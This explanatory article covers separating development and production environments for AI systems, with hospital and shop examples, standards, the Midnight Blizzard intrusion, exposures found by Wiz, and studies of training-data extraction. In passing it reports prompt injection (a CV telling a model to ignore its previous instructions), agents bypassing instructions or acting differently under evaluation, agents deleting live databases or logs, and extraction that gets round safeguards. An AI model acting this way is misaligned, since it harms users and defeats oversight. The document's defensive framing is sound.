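# Separating development and production environments for AI systems: data exposure, poisoning and containment

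## Development and production environments in AI work

In software engineering, an environment is a set of machines, data, accounts and network connections in which a system runs. Organisations that build software usually keep more than one. In a development environment, programmers build, tune and test a system, and they expect it to fail. In a production environment, the system serves real users or changes real records. Separation means the technical limits that stop data, credentials or actions in one environment from reaching another except by an approved route. The practice is older than today's AI systems, which make separation harder to maintain. Models learn from real data, so real data ends up in development environments, and some AI systems now act on their own with whatever access they have.

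### An ordinary release

Suppose a programmer wants to add a button to a hospital's booking website that lets patients cancel an appointment straight from a text-message reminder. She writes the code on her own workstation and runs it against a database of invented patients. Her first version cancels every appointment in the database, but no real patients are affected. She fixes the fault and moves the code to a shared test environment, where automated checks and human testers look for anything the button has broken elsewhere on the site.

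The next environment is staging, a copy of production that the team uses for the last tests before release. The team rehearses the release there by running the script that changes the database, then sends simulated traffic to see whether the site slows down. The copy has to match production closely, because a fault that depends on how the real servers are set up will not appear on a laptop. A manager then approves the change and the code goes live, perhaps for a small share of patients at first, with the old version ready to put back. Each approved move of code, data or a model from one environment to the next is called a promotion. Teams differ in how many environments they keep and what they call them, and many small teams test in the development environment.

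If the programmer had made her first mistake in production, the hospital would have lost its real appointment book. Preventing such accidents is the most obvious reason to separate the environments. Control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27002, a catalogue of security controls from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives other reasons. It is reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), a national edition identical to the international one. Developers and testers with access to production may run unauthorised or untested code there, bring the system down, or disclose confidential data. They also need a known and stable environment of their own, since test results are unreliable if somebody else is changing the system during the test. *Software Application Development*,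 from New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau, also recommends segregation, partly to limit the spread of malicious code.

Test systems are also weakly protected. Programmers give themselves broad access in development because they need to change things quickly, and few teams guard a table of invented patients as carefully as a real one. A real table copied into that environment loses much of its protection, even though production itself has not changed.

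### What the rules ask for

*Separate Production and Development Environments* (2008), a standard from the Georgia Technology Authority, a US state agency, sets out the older rule that production must be logically or physically separate from development and test. Developers may not enter production, or may enter only for troubleshooting, with all their activity recorded and monitored. Logon procedures and passwords must differ between the two sides. Agencies must have procedures for transferring software or hardware into production, and where they cannot physically separate the environments, they must secure development at least as well as production. The stated aim is to prevent changes that would damage a live system's integrity or availability. The standard has no clause on copying production data into a test system.

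Under the broader control 8.31, organisations should run development and production in different domains, for example on separate virtual or physical machines, and document the rules for moving software from one to the other. They should try changes in a test or staging environment first, and test in production only in defined and approved circumstances. Compilers, editors and other development tools should not be accessible from production systems that do not need them. Menus should show which environment the user is in, to reduce the risk of running a command in the wrong one. Nobody should copy sensitive information into development or test systems unless those systems have equivalent controls.

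The control also recommends that no single person be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval. Development and test environments should have their own patches, access control, monitoring and backups. Under a companion control on test information, 8.33, teams that use copies of live data should get separate authorisation for each copy, log its use, remove or mask the sensitive parts, and delete the copy as soon as the test is over.

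The drafters accept that organisations sometimes deliberately blur the boundary between development and production by trying a product on a few pilot users or on their own staff. They also accept that acceptance tests can need large volumes of data as close as possible to production data. The guidance on live product testing and on production data was new in the 2022 edition, according to *Ensuring Secure Separation of Development, Test, and Production Environments*, a guide by the compliance vendor ISMS.online.

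The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) set out three controls: organisations segregate their development, testing, staging and production environments; developers write and modify software only in the development environment; and production data is used in another environment only if that environment is at least as secure as production.

### The life of an AI system

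All these rules depend on programmers being able to do most of their work without real data. They can do so for the cancellation button, but a modern AI model is different because nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deep learning produces a network of simple processing nodes, and the strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. During training, the network works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. The examples determine what the model learns, so the model's quality depends partly on the quality of the data.

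Suppose the same hospital now wants an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages.

The first step is to collect data. For the general-purpose model underneath the assistant, an AI company has gathered an immense number of examples from across the internet, then filtered out duplicates and some harmful or private material. For the hospital's purposes, engineers pull several years of message threads from the booking system. They do this work in development, but the threads come from production and concern real patients. Vendors of machine-learning platforms recommend something close to this arrangement. Databricks advises that data scientists in the development workspace should "ideally" have read-only access to production data, and Microsoft describes a design with the same access, or else a mirrored or redacted copy. Microsoft's design runs on Databricks' platform, so the two are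 hardly independent sources, and neither shows how many firms follow the advice. Read-only access keeps an engineer from damaging the records but not from seeing them.

Pre-training, or training in the full sense, happens in the AI company's development environment, which holds the large collection of internet data used for it. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to any particular task.

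Fine-tuning means training that model further on a narrower set of examples. The hospital's engineers train it on old patient messages paired with the replies that staff sent, which adjusts its weights so that its replies become more like the hospital's own. They may also ask nurses to rate the model's drafts and use the ratings as training data. This is also development work, and the development environment now holds thousands of real conversations about people's health.

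Evaluation then begins in development. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024), a survey of how organisations build and run machine-learning models, says engineers usually test the model on a held-out set of examples kept out of training. For the hospital, those are more real messages. The model then moves to staging, which is less clearly separated from production. *AI Application Operations* (2026) lists shadow deployment among the usual steps. In shadow deployment, a new model runs in parallel with the production system without affecting its outputs. The hospital's candidate model would read today's messages and draft replies that no patient sees, so it would handle live data while still under test. Engineers may also run A/B tests, which compare two models, or a model and human decision-makers, in a live or simulated setting.

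At deployment, the hospital moves the model into production. By then, developers have combined it with an interface, content filters and links to other software to form the AI system that patients use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system. The data in production consists of what patients type and what the assistant writes back. The training set can stay in development, but the weights trained on it have to move to production.

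Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. This does not change the model's weights. The hospital might keep its clinic timetables in such a store, along with internal guidance that patients should not read in full. Although the store is in production, *Development-time threats*, part of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) guide to AI security, recommends protecting it with the same controls as training data, since both affect the model's behavior.

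The assistant becomes outdated as clinics move and patients ask about new treatments, so the hospital retrains it. In the process that Microsoft describes, a schedule or a drop in some performance measure can trigger retraining on new production data, after which the model goes back through staging and testing. Each retraining therefore sends data from production back towards development, the opposite direction to code and models. Some organisations train a model continuously on data from live use, and OWASP points out that part of the training data then sits in the production environment as well.

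### Where the sensitive data sits

In the appointment-booking example, sensitive records were kept in production and the programmer worked with invented ones. OWASP argues that AI work typically brings sensitive data into the development environment, because training needs real data and real data is typically sensitive. The old rules were meant to keep such data out of development. For this reason, OWASP judges that control 8.31 covers AI only partly.

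OWASP describes the reversal inconsistently. In its comment on control 8.31, it writes that development typically has the sensitive data "instead of the production environment". Elsewhere in the same guide, it says organisations need to extend data protection from the live system to development, which implies that both need it. The second description is better because production still holds sensitive data. The hospital's message threads remain in the booking system after the engineers have copied them for fine-tuning, the assistant takes in new ones every day, and retrieval stores add more.

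The premise about real data is also somewhat too broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a shift in the later stages of training towards synthetic data, which algorithms or simulations generate to mimic real data. A hospital that rented a finished model and gave it only a retrieval store would also have no training set of its own to protect, and its confidential data would remain in production. Cost pushes organisations towards this arrangement, since fine-tuning a large model is expensive and difficult and retrieval may be enough. OWASP's point applies fully to organisations that train or fine-tune on their own records.

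Control 8.31 is an awkward fit for those organisations. Its declared purpose is to protect production from development and test activities. Only one of its main recommendations concerns sensitive data moving from production into development and testing, and it treats such copying as an exception, acceptable where the receiving system has equivalent controls. AI teams copy this data routinely, so its protection depends mostly on having equivalent controls in an environment where people try unfamiliar software libraries and expect things to break. The data needs protection from alteration as well as unauthorised access, because an attacker who changes training examples can change how the finished model behaves, an attack known as poisoning. OWASP's remedies include dividing development itself into separate data areas, each with its own access rights.

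### Credentials and agents

Permissions can cross between environments as well as data, usually through a credential such as a password, key or token, which proves an identity and carries its permissions. A database will normally obey anyone who presents a valid key. This is why Georgia insisted on different logons, so that someone who obtains a development password cannot use it in production. But if a programmer leaves a production key in a settings file on a development machine, anyone who can read the file can reach production, even if the two environments run on separate servers. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants automatic scans that find credentials in new code and block them from the central code store. Sharing a workspace can also give people the wrong permissions. According to Microsoft's *Explore an MLOps architecture*, a single workspace for development and production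 means less to manage, but the same access roles then apply to both, so some people may get too much access or too little.

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a database connection. The surrounding software, often called scaffolding, passes the model a goal and a list of tools. The model picks an action, the scaffolding executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done. Suppose a hospital administrator wants to clear out duplicate bookings, and the model misidentifies which ones are duplicates. An agent with write access to the database would delete valid appointments, whereas a chatbot would only give bad advice, which the administrator could ignore.

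Some agents serve users in production, while others write and test code in development, often with the credentials of the programmer who started them. In the Australian guidelines, the term "software developers" covers both humans and AI, so the controls on segregated environments also apply to coding agents. The September 2026 edition also applies the principle of least privilege specifically to agents. Under this principle, each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. An agent's tools should stay within both the user's access rights and a separate authorisation for the task. For example, if an administrator who may delete bookings asks an agent only to count them, the agent should have read-only access to the bookings table.

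## How environments differ in data, permissions and possible impact

An agent that can only count bookings can do far less damage than one that can delete them, even if both run on the same server, which the team calls production. To judge an environment, a team needs to know what data it holds, what permissions its programs have, and what its impact profile is. The impact profile describes what an error or attack there can change, how widely, and whether anyone can undo it.

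### Data, permissions and impact profile

The data in an environment is everything that people and programs there can read, wherever it is stored. If engineers in development have read-only access to the production database, that database counts as data in development, even if nobody has copied it.

Permissions are everything that programs in the environment can do with the credentials and network connections within their reach, including actions that nobody intended and that no program has yet taken. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls an agent's permissions its "action-space" and distinguishes them from its autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that follows a fixed script can empty a bank account if its permissions allow it, while one that plans every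 step itself may do no harm inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a running program can reach. The number of tools an agent has can also be a misleading measure of its permissions, because a single tool that operates a browser and desktop lets the agent do nearly anything a person at that computer could do.

An impact profile covers reach, reversibility and who bears the harm. Reach is how many records, systems or people a failure can affect. Reversibility is whether someone can restore the earlier state, and how much work or money that would take. The harm may fall on engineers who lose an afternoon's work, on the company, on its customers, or on strangers. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Sales and contracts are also hard to reverse, because they create obligations to somebody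 else.

Read-only access can also cause lasting harm. An administrator can restore a damaged database from a backup but cannot undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger. Reversibility ratings can easily overlook this. Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case study IMDA published, scored every type of internal IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review the work. It then let its agent handle 60% of tickets without an engineer, including access requests, which it classes as fully reversible. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the person may already have read confidential data. Dayos bars the agent from another 10% of tickets, including production deployments and changes to permissions.

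An impact profile leaves out how likely a failure is. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists autonomy and task complexity among the factors that affect likelihood. Errors are most likely in development, where the code is newest, but a team can still prevent them from causing harm even if it cannot make them rare.

The name "staging" does not determine an environment's data, permissions or possible impact. One company's staging environment may have made-up customer records and no outside connections, while another's has last night's copy of the customer database and a working payment key. Fordham University's *Limitations on Production Data on Non-Production Environments Policy* uses development, test, stage and sandbox as alternative names for any application environment that "allows testing without impacting University operations". Because that definition depends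 on impact, a staging server that could change live student records would fall outside it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the same reasoning to data. Its control on live data, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, requires organisations to protect a preproduction environment at the same level as any live data in it. A related NIST control, reproduced in Tenable's *Separate Test Environments*, requires that activity in the test environment not affect operations and that operational information not pass inadvertently into the test environment.

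### A support model with a refund tool

Suppose an online shop fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions and gives it a tool that pays refunds. A careful team might set up its environments like this:

| | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Past support conversations with names, addresses and card details masked; invented orders | Invented customers and orders in the same format as real ones | Live conversations, real orders and customer accounts |
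| **Permissions** | A dummy refund tool that records each request and pays nothing | The payment company's test service, which responds like the real one but moves no money | Refunds of up to $100 on the current customer's own orders; staff approve larger ones |
| **Impact profile** | Engineers lose work and restore it from a copy; a leak reveals only masked conversations | Testers rebuild the environment and the release is late | Customers and the shop can lose money or privacy; staff can cancel a refund until the nightly payment run but cannot recall a leaked conversation |

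An engineer might replace the masked conversations in development with the originals because masking has made the model handle names poorly. The refund tool would still be a dummy, so no money could move. But anyone who works in development, or breaks into it, could read customers' addresses and complaints, and a leak would harm those customers. The US tax authority, the IRS, warns in its guidance on testing with live data that organisations often configure test systems less securely than production.

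A staging environment that contains only masked data and invented customers can still cause harm if it has production permissions. For example, someone might copy a settings file from production that includes the live payment key. Invented order numbers in the real format will sometimes match real orders, so a load test that sends ten thousand refund requests overnight could pay real people for goods they never returned.

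In production, if a small change lets the refund tool accept any order number, and not just the current customer's, one person who finds wording that persuades the model can use that wording on every order in the shop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar hypothetical case. A company connects a scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without properly reviewing what the component may do. The agent also keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up, so an attacker who takes over the component can call sensitive account functions. Because the company has divided the environment poorly, the attacker can then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

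The impact profile can also worsen while data and permissions stay the same. Suppose the shop starts paying refunds instantly. The model still reads the same records and has the same $100 limit. But if a fault one evening makes it approve every request, the money will be gone by morning. Previously, staff could have cancelled the refunds before the nightly run.

### Cases that the usual names misdescribe

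Suppose a programmer runs a coding agent on her laptop, which most teams would call a development environment, and a settings file there contains a key to the production database. The laptop's data and permissions then include any that the key grants, so its possible impact is at least as serious as that of the production database. Asking the agent only to correct a spelling mistake makes an accident less likely but no less severe, and coding agents have deleted live databases. IMDA advises organisations not to install OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant, on people's main work or personal devices if these hold sensitive data, and to give it its own credentials.

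A model that only employees use is in production if they rely on it for real work or it changes real records, even though their company may think of it as a trial. It can also have a large impact despite its small audience. *Know Your Risks*, Stanford University's classification of AI agents for its own use, gives the main risk of an assistant that works for one person under that person's credentials as data leaving the university. For agents in internal workflows, which frequently have elevated privileges, it gives the main risk as "privileged action at scale". One of its examples is a tool that screens CVs, which can harm applicants who never use it. A staff-only search tool that reads low-risk documents and changes nothing belongs in Stanford's lowest tier.

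A training run with internet access may involve no customer data or credentials, but it can still send requests to any public server, so its failures can affect people who have no connection with the company. An organisation that checks only its own production systems will miss this risk, because the requests can reach other organisations' production systems. IMDA points out that an agent with outside access can disrupt other systems by making too many requests, and that untrusted web content can manipulate the agent. Internet access therefore increases both the likelihood of a failure and its possible impact. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend training agents in simulated, controlled environments, where they can learn the consequences of actions without doing real harm.

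A new model in shadow deployment receives production data, even though the team discards its answers. Whether it also has production permissions depends on its tools. If the shop runs a new support model this way, discarding the model's reply to a customer does not cancel a refund, because the refund tool acts as soon as the model calls it. The team also has to replace the real refund tool with the dummy. The model then cannot issue refunds, but it still receives customers' messages and its logs still store them, so those messages need the same protection as in production.

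### The argument for separation

The argument for separating development from production is that development has to tolerate failures, and it can do so only if they cannot reach live systems. Instructions to a model do not guarantee its behaviour, so a technical limit has to contain those failures.

Failures of the system being built are tolerable in development because engineers find out how a model goes wrong by letting it go wrong. With agents, they often provoke failures on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents inputs about which the agents are highly uncertain, to discover unexpected behaviour, and attacking them in sandboxes before release. If the shop's engineers never let the model attempt a wrong refund in development, customers will probably be the first to discover that it makes wrong refunds. The theft of unmasked customer conversations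 from a development server is intolerable, but it is a failure of the protection around the work rather than of the system being built.

Failure can be allowed to reach live systems if somebody knows and accepts the largest possible damage beforehand, so the premise that it must never reach them is too strong. Companies release a new version to one customer in a hundred, watch it, and withdraw it if it causes problems. Control 8.31, the international standard's rule on separate environments, permits testing in production in approved circumstances. The shop could let an experimental model pay refunds of up to $5, with a daily total of $200, and lose little. This trial meets the condition if the payment software enforces both limits. The staging server with the live payment key does not, because nobody knows the key is there. On this argument, a team needs a firm limit on impact, and complete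 isolation is the simplest way to get one, though not the only way.

The premise about instructions is the most open to dispute. Models follow most instructions, and developers keep training them to follow instructions better. Companies also give human programmers access to production under written policies, even though people make mistakes. So it may seem enough to tell the model to leave live systems alone.

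*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why instructions are a weak safeguard when a model also reads text from outsiders. A database engine processes commands and stored data differently, so programmers can make sure it never executes the text in a customer's name field as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the outside text together and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Current models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the outside text. In David C's example of prompt injection, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. He accepts that developers can make such attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training models to prioritise instructions,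 but he thinks these measures may never stop them completely, because the model itself makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

This weakens the comparison with employees. A model that handles 999 out of 1,000 ordinary messages correctly may still fail on the one that an attacker has spent a week composing, and the attacker can send that message again. Organisations do not rely on policy alone for people either, as Georgia's rule on separate passwords puts a technical limit on programmers.

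Instructions can also fail when there is no attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. An agent that follows instructions can also do damage. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also "clean up the firewall logs". The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

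Technical limits can also fail. Engineers misconfigure them, and a model that is good at finding security flaws may find one in its own sandbox. But even imperfect limits can be better than instructions. If staging has no live payment key and no other route to the payment system, the model cannot pay a refund from there, whatever it reads or tries to do. Engineers can look for stray keys before a test begins, but they cannot check in advance how a model will respond to every possible message.

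Some would prefer to have a person approve each risky action, which works as a technical limit if software blocks the action until the person agrees. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals this way where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. It also warns that people who must oversee agents continuously may come to trust them too readily or start ignoring alerts.

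David C likewise wants designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, if the shop would not give customers a button that refunds them $100 without any check, it should not let the model pay $100 refunds while reading their messages.

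### How a test account led to corporate email

An intrusion at Microsoft shows how permissions can connect environments even when their data is separate. The company attributes it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft's first disclosure (2024), the attack began in late November 2023 in an old test tenant. A tenant is an organisation's compartment in a cloud service, with its own users and applications. The attackers tried likely passwords on a small number of accounts, making few attempts and routing them through home internet connections to avoid notice. They got into one account that did not require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password.

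Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) describes the next steps. The attackers found and took over an old test application that used OAuth, an open standard that lets applications reach data through tokens. The application had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The attackers created more applications and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. They then used the old test application to grant the new ones a role that gives access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. By then the attackers had accessed a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and had taken some emails and attachments.

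Even if the test tenant had contained only invented data, a breach of it could have exposed the executives' mailboxes, because one application had permissions that could be used to gain access to them. Microsoft does not explain in its account why a test application had such access.

In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems or source code. It evidently counted corporate email separately from production, although email that employees use every day is itself a production service. In a March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that the attackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. They were also trying to use secrets found in the emails, some of which customers and Microsoft had shared with each other. A password in an email is both data and a permission, so an attacker who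 can only read email may gain access to other systems. Microsoft had still found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the customer-facing systems that Microsoft hosts.

Microsoft's current policies would require multifactor authentication if a team set up the same tenant today. That would have made the first break-in harder, but it would not have removed the test application's access to the corporate environment. The attackers had needed only one account and one application, and *Security above all else* (2024) commits Microsoft to removing all unused and legacy systems and strictly isolating production. *Securing our future* (2024) reports that by September 2024 the company had eliminated 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, and had introduced a system that gives new test tenants secure defaults and a limited lifetime. *Securing our future* (2026) puts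 the number of unused applications removed at 1.4 million and "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7%. These are Microsoft's own figures, and its announcement does not define the second one.

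## Live data exposed in development

Live data usually gets into development without any intruder, because an engineer copies it there. At Microsoft, by contrast, intruders had to find the permission that led from a test system to live email. Singh and Bidasaria explain in *AI strategy blind spot* that developers want realistic data for quick tests, and copying it from production is the fastest way to get it. In their experience, companies treat the places that hold these copies as temporary, but the copies can stay there for years.

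### One patient's message

A patient at the hospital from the earlier examples sends a message through the booking system to move an appointment at the fertility clinic and give her new phone number. In production, only that clinic's staff can open the message, the system logs each access, and the hospital deletes the message after three years. The engineers later decide to fine-tune a model on old messages.

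The first copy goes into a training store, a folder in cloud storage that holds several years of messages in a few large files. Everyone who prepares data, trains the model or administers the storage can read it. The booking system enforced the rule about clinic staff, but anyone who can open one of these files can read messages from every clinic. The storage service records at most that somebody opened a file, so the hospital can no longer tell who read which message. If the patient asks the hospital to delete her message, a clerk removes it from the booking system, but the copy stays in the training store. OWASP adds that when a model runs in an outside company's cloud, the training data has to go there too.

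An engineer then opens the data in a notebook, a document that combines code with its output. She prints twenty rows to check the format, and the notebook saves them beneath the code. The file now contains the patient's message as ordinary text. If she emails it to a colleague or adds it to the team's code repository, people without permission to open the training store can read the message.

Next, a badly formatted date in the patient's message stops the training program, which writes the whole message to its log so that someone can find the fault. Operations staff can read the log, and so can any outside company that stores it. Software could hide or delete the phone number in the booking system because it had its own labelled field, but the number is harder for software to find in the log, where it is a few digits in a long line of text.

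The engineers also set aside five hundred messages, including hers, as an evaluation set. Nurses read them to score the model's drafts, and the hospital sends them to a supplier bidding for the contract so that it can compare the supplier's model with the others. The three-year deletion rule is hardest to keep for this set. Engineers can compare this year's model with last year's only if both answer the same messages, so they have a reason to keep the set indefinitely.

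Finally, fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights. If the model has stored a phone number, nobody can read it directly from the weights as they could from a file, but anyone who can prompt the model may be able to extract it. After promotion to production, that includes every patient who uses the assistant. Access rules can't restrict a single fact inside the weights. To be sure of removing the message, the hospital would have to train the model again without it.

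### The chance that a copy leaks

The message now exists in five places outside the booking system, and will soon exist in ten as colleagues save their own copies. If each copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten leaks within a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Over five years it is about 64%. If the hospital deletes five of the ten copies at the start, the yearly figure falls to just under 10%.

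In practice, copies do not leak independently. Several may sit in one storage account, where a single wrong setting exposes them all. If the ten always leaked together, the chance of any leak would be only 2% a year, but every copy would get out at once. If no two ever leaked in the same year, the chance would be 20%. Any other pattern of dependence gives a figure between these two, provided that 2% is right for each copy. It may be too low for some. Nobody monitors a forgotten copy, and a notebook that contains the password to the training store makes the store more likely to leak.

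### Two exposures

Wiz, a cloud security company, has found two large exposures at AI developers. The first began in July 2020, when Microsoft's AI researchers published some image-recognition models and put a download link in a public code repository on GitHub. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that gives anyone who has it access to files in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* (2023), the token gave access to the whole storage account, not just the models. The account held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. The token also let its holder delete or overwrite files. In October 2021, the day after it was due to expire,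 someone extended it to 2051.

Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. Microsoft (2023) states that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. Its scanner had already detected the link, but the alert was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft fixed that fault and extended GitHub's automatic scan to flag any SAS token that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long. Its storage team recommends that tokens last an hour or less. Neither company reports that anyone besides Wiz used the link.

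The backups, which were unrelated to the published models, were exposed because they shared a storage account with files meant for the public. Wiz recommends a dedicated account for anything an organisation shares externally. An administrator could easily have missed the problem because Azure had no central list of the tokens that grant this kind of access, and the account still looked private.

The second case did involve users' data. In January 2025, Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had just drawn worldwide attention. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that anyone on the internet could open and control without a password. It held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with chat histories in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.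 Wiz published its findings on 29 January, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a ‘rookie’ cyber error*.

This may have been a development system, since one of the database's two addresses began with "dev", but the other did not, and Wiz does not call it a development database. Either live chats had ended up in development, or a production log store had a misleading address. In both cases, users' conversations had gone into a log without even a password.

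### How a model carries records into production

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text in its examples. The hospital wants the model to learn phrases such as "I need to move my appointment", which appear in thousands of messages. A phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict its digits reliably only by storing something specific to that number. Researchers call this memorisation. Extraction means recovering memorised text by prompting the model.

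*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three forms of memorisation. In the verbatim form, the model gives the patient's phone number when prompted with the exact text that preceded it in training, so an attacker must already have most of the message. In the associative form, the model gives the number when prompted with her name or another fact about her. In the extractable form, it gives the number in response to a general request for phone numbers, so an attacker needs to know nothing about her.

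*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known extraction from a commercial model. The researchers spent $200 on queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained real details that the model had memorised. The attack failed on every other production model they tested. The passages apparently came from pre-training on internet text, not from fine-tuning.

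In one check, they used ordinary prompts to give the model the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already recited. It completed only 3.5% of them. A team that relied on this test before release would have concluded that the model had memorised very little.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four later commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Plain requests were enough for Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to get round the safeguards of the other two. Most of their experiments, on eleven books under copyright, recovered 10% or less. All four models have since had successors. Commercial safeguards therefore did not reliably stop extraction in these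 tests. However, the results are a poor guide to the risk for a patient's message, because a famous book probably appears in training data many times.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repetition in fine-tuning data affects how often a model reproduces contact details. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus short passages containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the text that preceded a value and checked whether the value appeared in the reply. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of the values that had appeared five times, 64.4% of those repeated ten times and 94.7% of those repeated twenty times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none of the values that had appeared ten times,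 but 61.7% of those that had appeared fifty times.

Some values were repeated more often than others, so the researchers also ran a check using the same 50 values at every repetition count. One model, Gemma 2 2B, reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 98% after fifty. If the hospital's model behaved similarly, the patient who wrote once would be at little risk, but someone with a chronic illness who had signed fifty messages with the same number would be at much more.

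Repetition predicted memorisation much less well in a study of real medical records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up care plans, using 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. How often a name appeared in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger.

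Both findings can be right because the training tasks differed. Noor and colleagues trained their models to output the private value, so storing it helped with the task. In the Munich records, patients' names appeared only in the input, and a good care plan did not require them. The hospital's assistant falls between these cases because staff replies often repeat a patient's name or number.

The Munich study also found very little exact extraction. Given the text before a name, the model produced one correct name both before and after fine-tuning. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, it produced 25 correct names before fine-tuning and 91 after, but only 15 distinct names in each case. A model not trained on a record can still produce a common name from it by chance, so a leak test needs to compare the fine-tuned model with the untuned one.

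A team cannot easily tell in advance which records are at risk, so it has to attempt the extraction to find out. Noor and colleagues used a test designed to detect whether a model trained on a given example, and checked whether its scores predicted which values they could extract. The test scored 0.544 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Remedies and what they cost

Leaving data out of training is the surest remedy, since a model cannot memorise what it never receives. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* calls this data minimisation and lists it among its controls for training, along with anonymisation and pseudonymisation. The hospital loses little by leaving out phone numbers, but if it leaves out every message to the fertility clinic, the assistant will probably write worse replies to fertility patients.

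Removing duplicates is easier but less effective. Nasr and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data only slightly reduced the amount they could extract, and attributed this to coarse filtering. For example, a filter that looks for duplicate messages will miss a phone number repeated at the bottom of fifty different messages.

Masking replaces sensitive details with invented ones. In joint guidance, NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) recommend realistic substitutes that preserve the distribution of values, so that the model still learns what real messages look like. The main difficulty is finding the details. Names are harder for software to recognise than phone numbers because they have no fixed format. To find personal details in the discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues combined pattern matching, a language model and manual checks. A process that catches 99%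 of 100,000 names still misses a thousand. Masking also leaves the events in a message unchanged, so a message about the only triplets born in a small town that year identifies its author without a name. With pseudonymisation, the hospital gives each patient a consistent false name and can still follow her from one message to the next, but it then has to guard the table that links false names to real ones.

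The hospital should mask the messages before training, not only in the copies it shares afterwards. An attacker who exploits verbatim memorisation needs the text around a name, and a masked record contains that text. If the hospital trained the model on the original messages, the attacker can give the model a masked record and have it fill in the gap. Szep and colleagues assume such an attacker in their tests.

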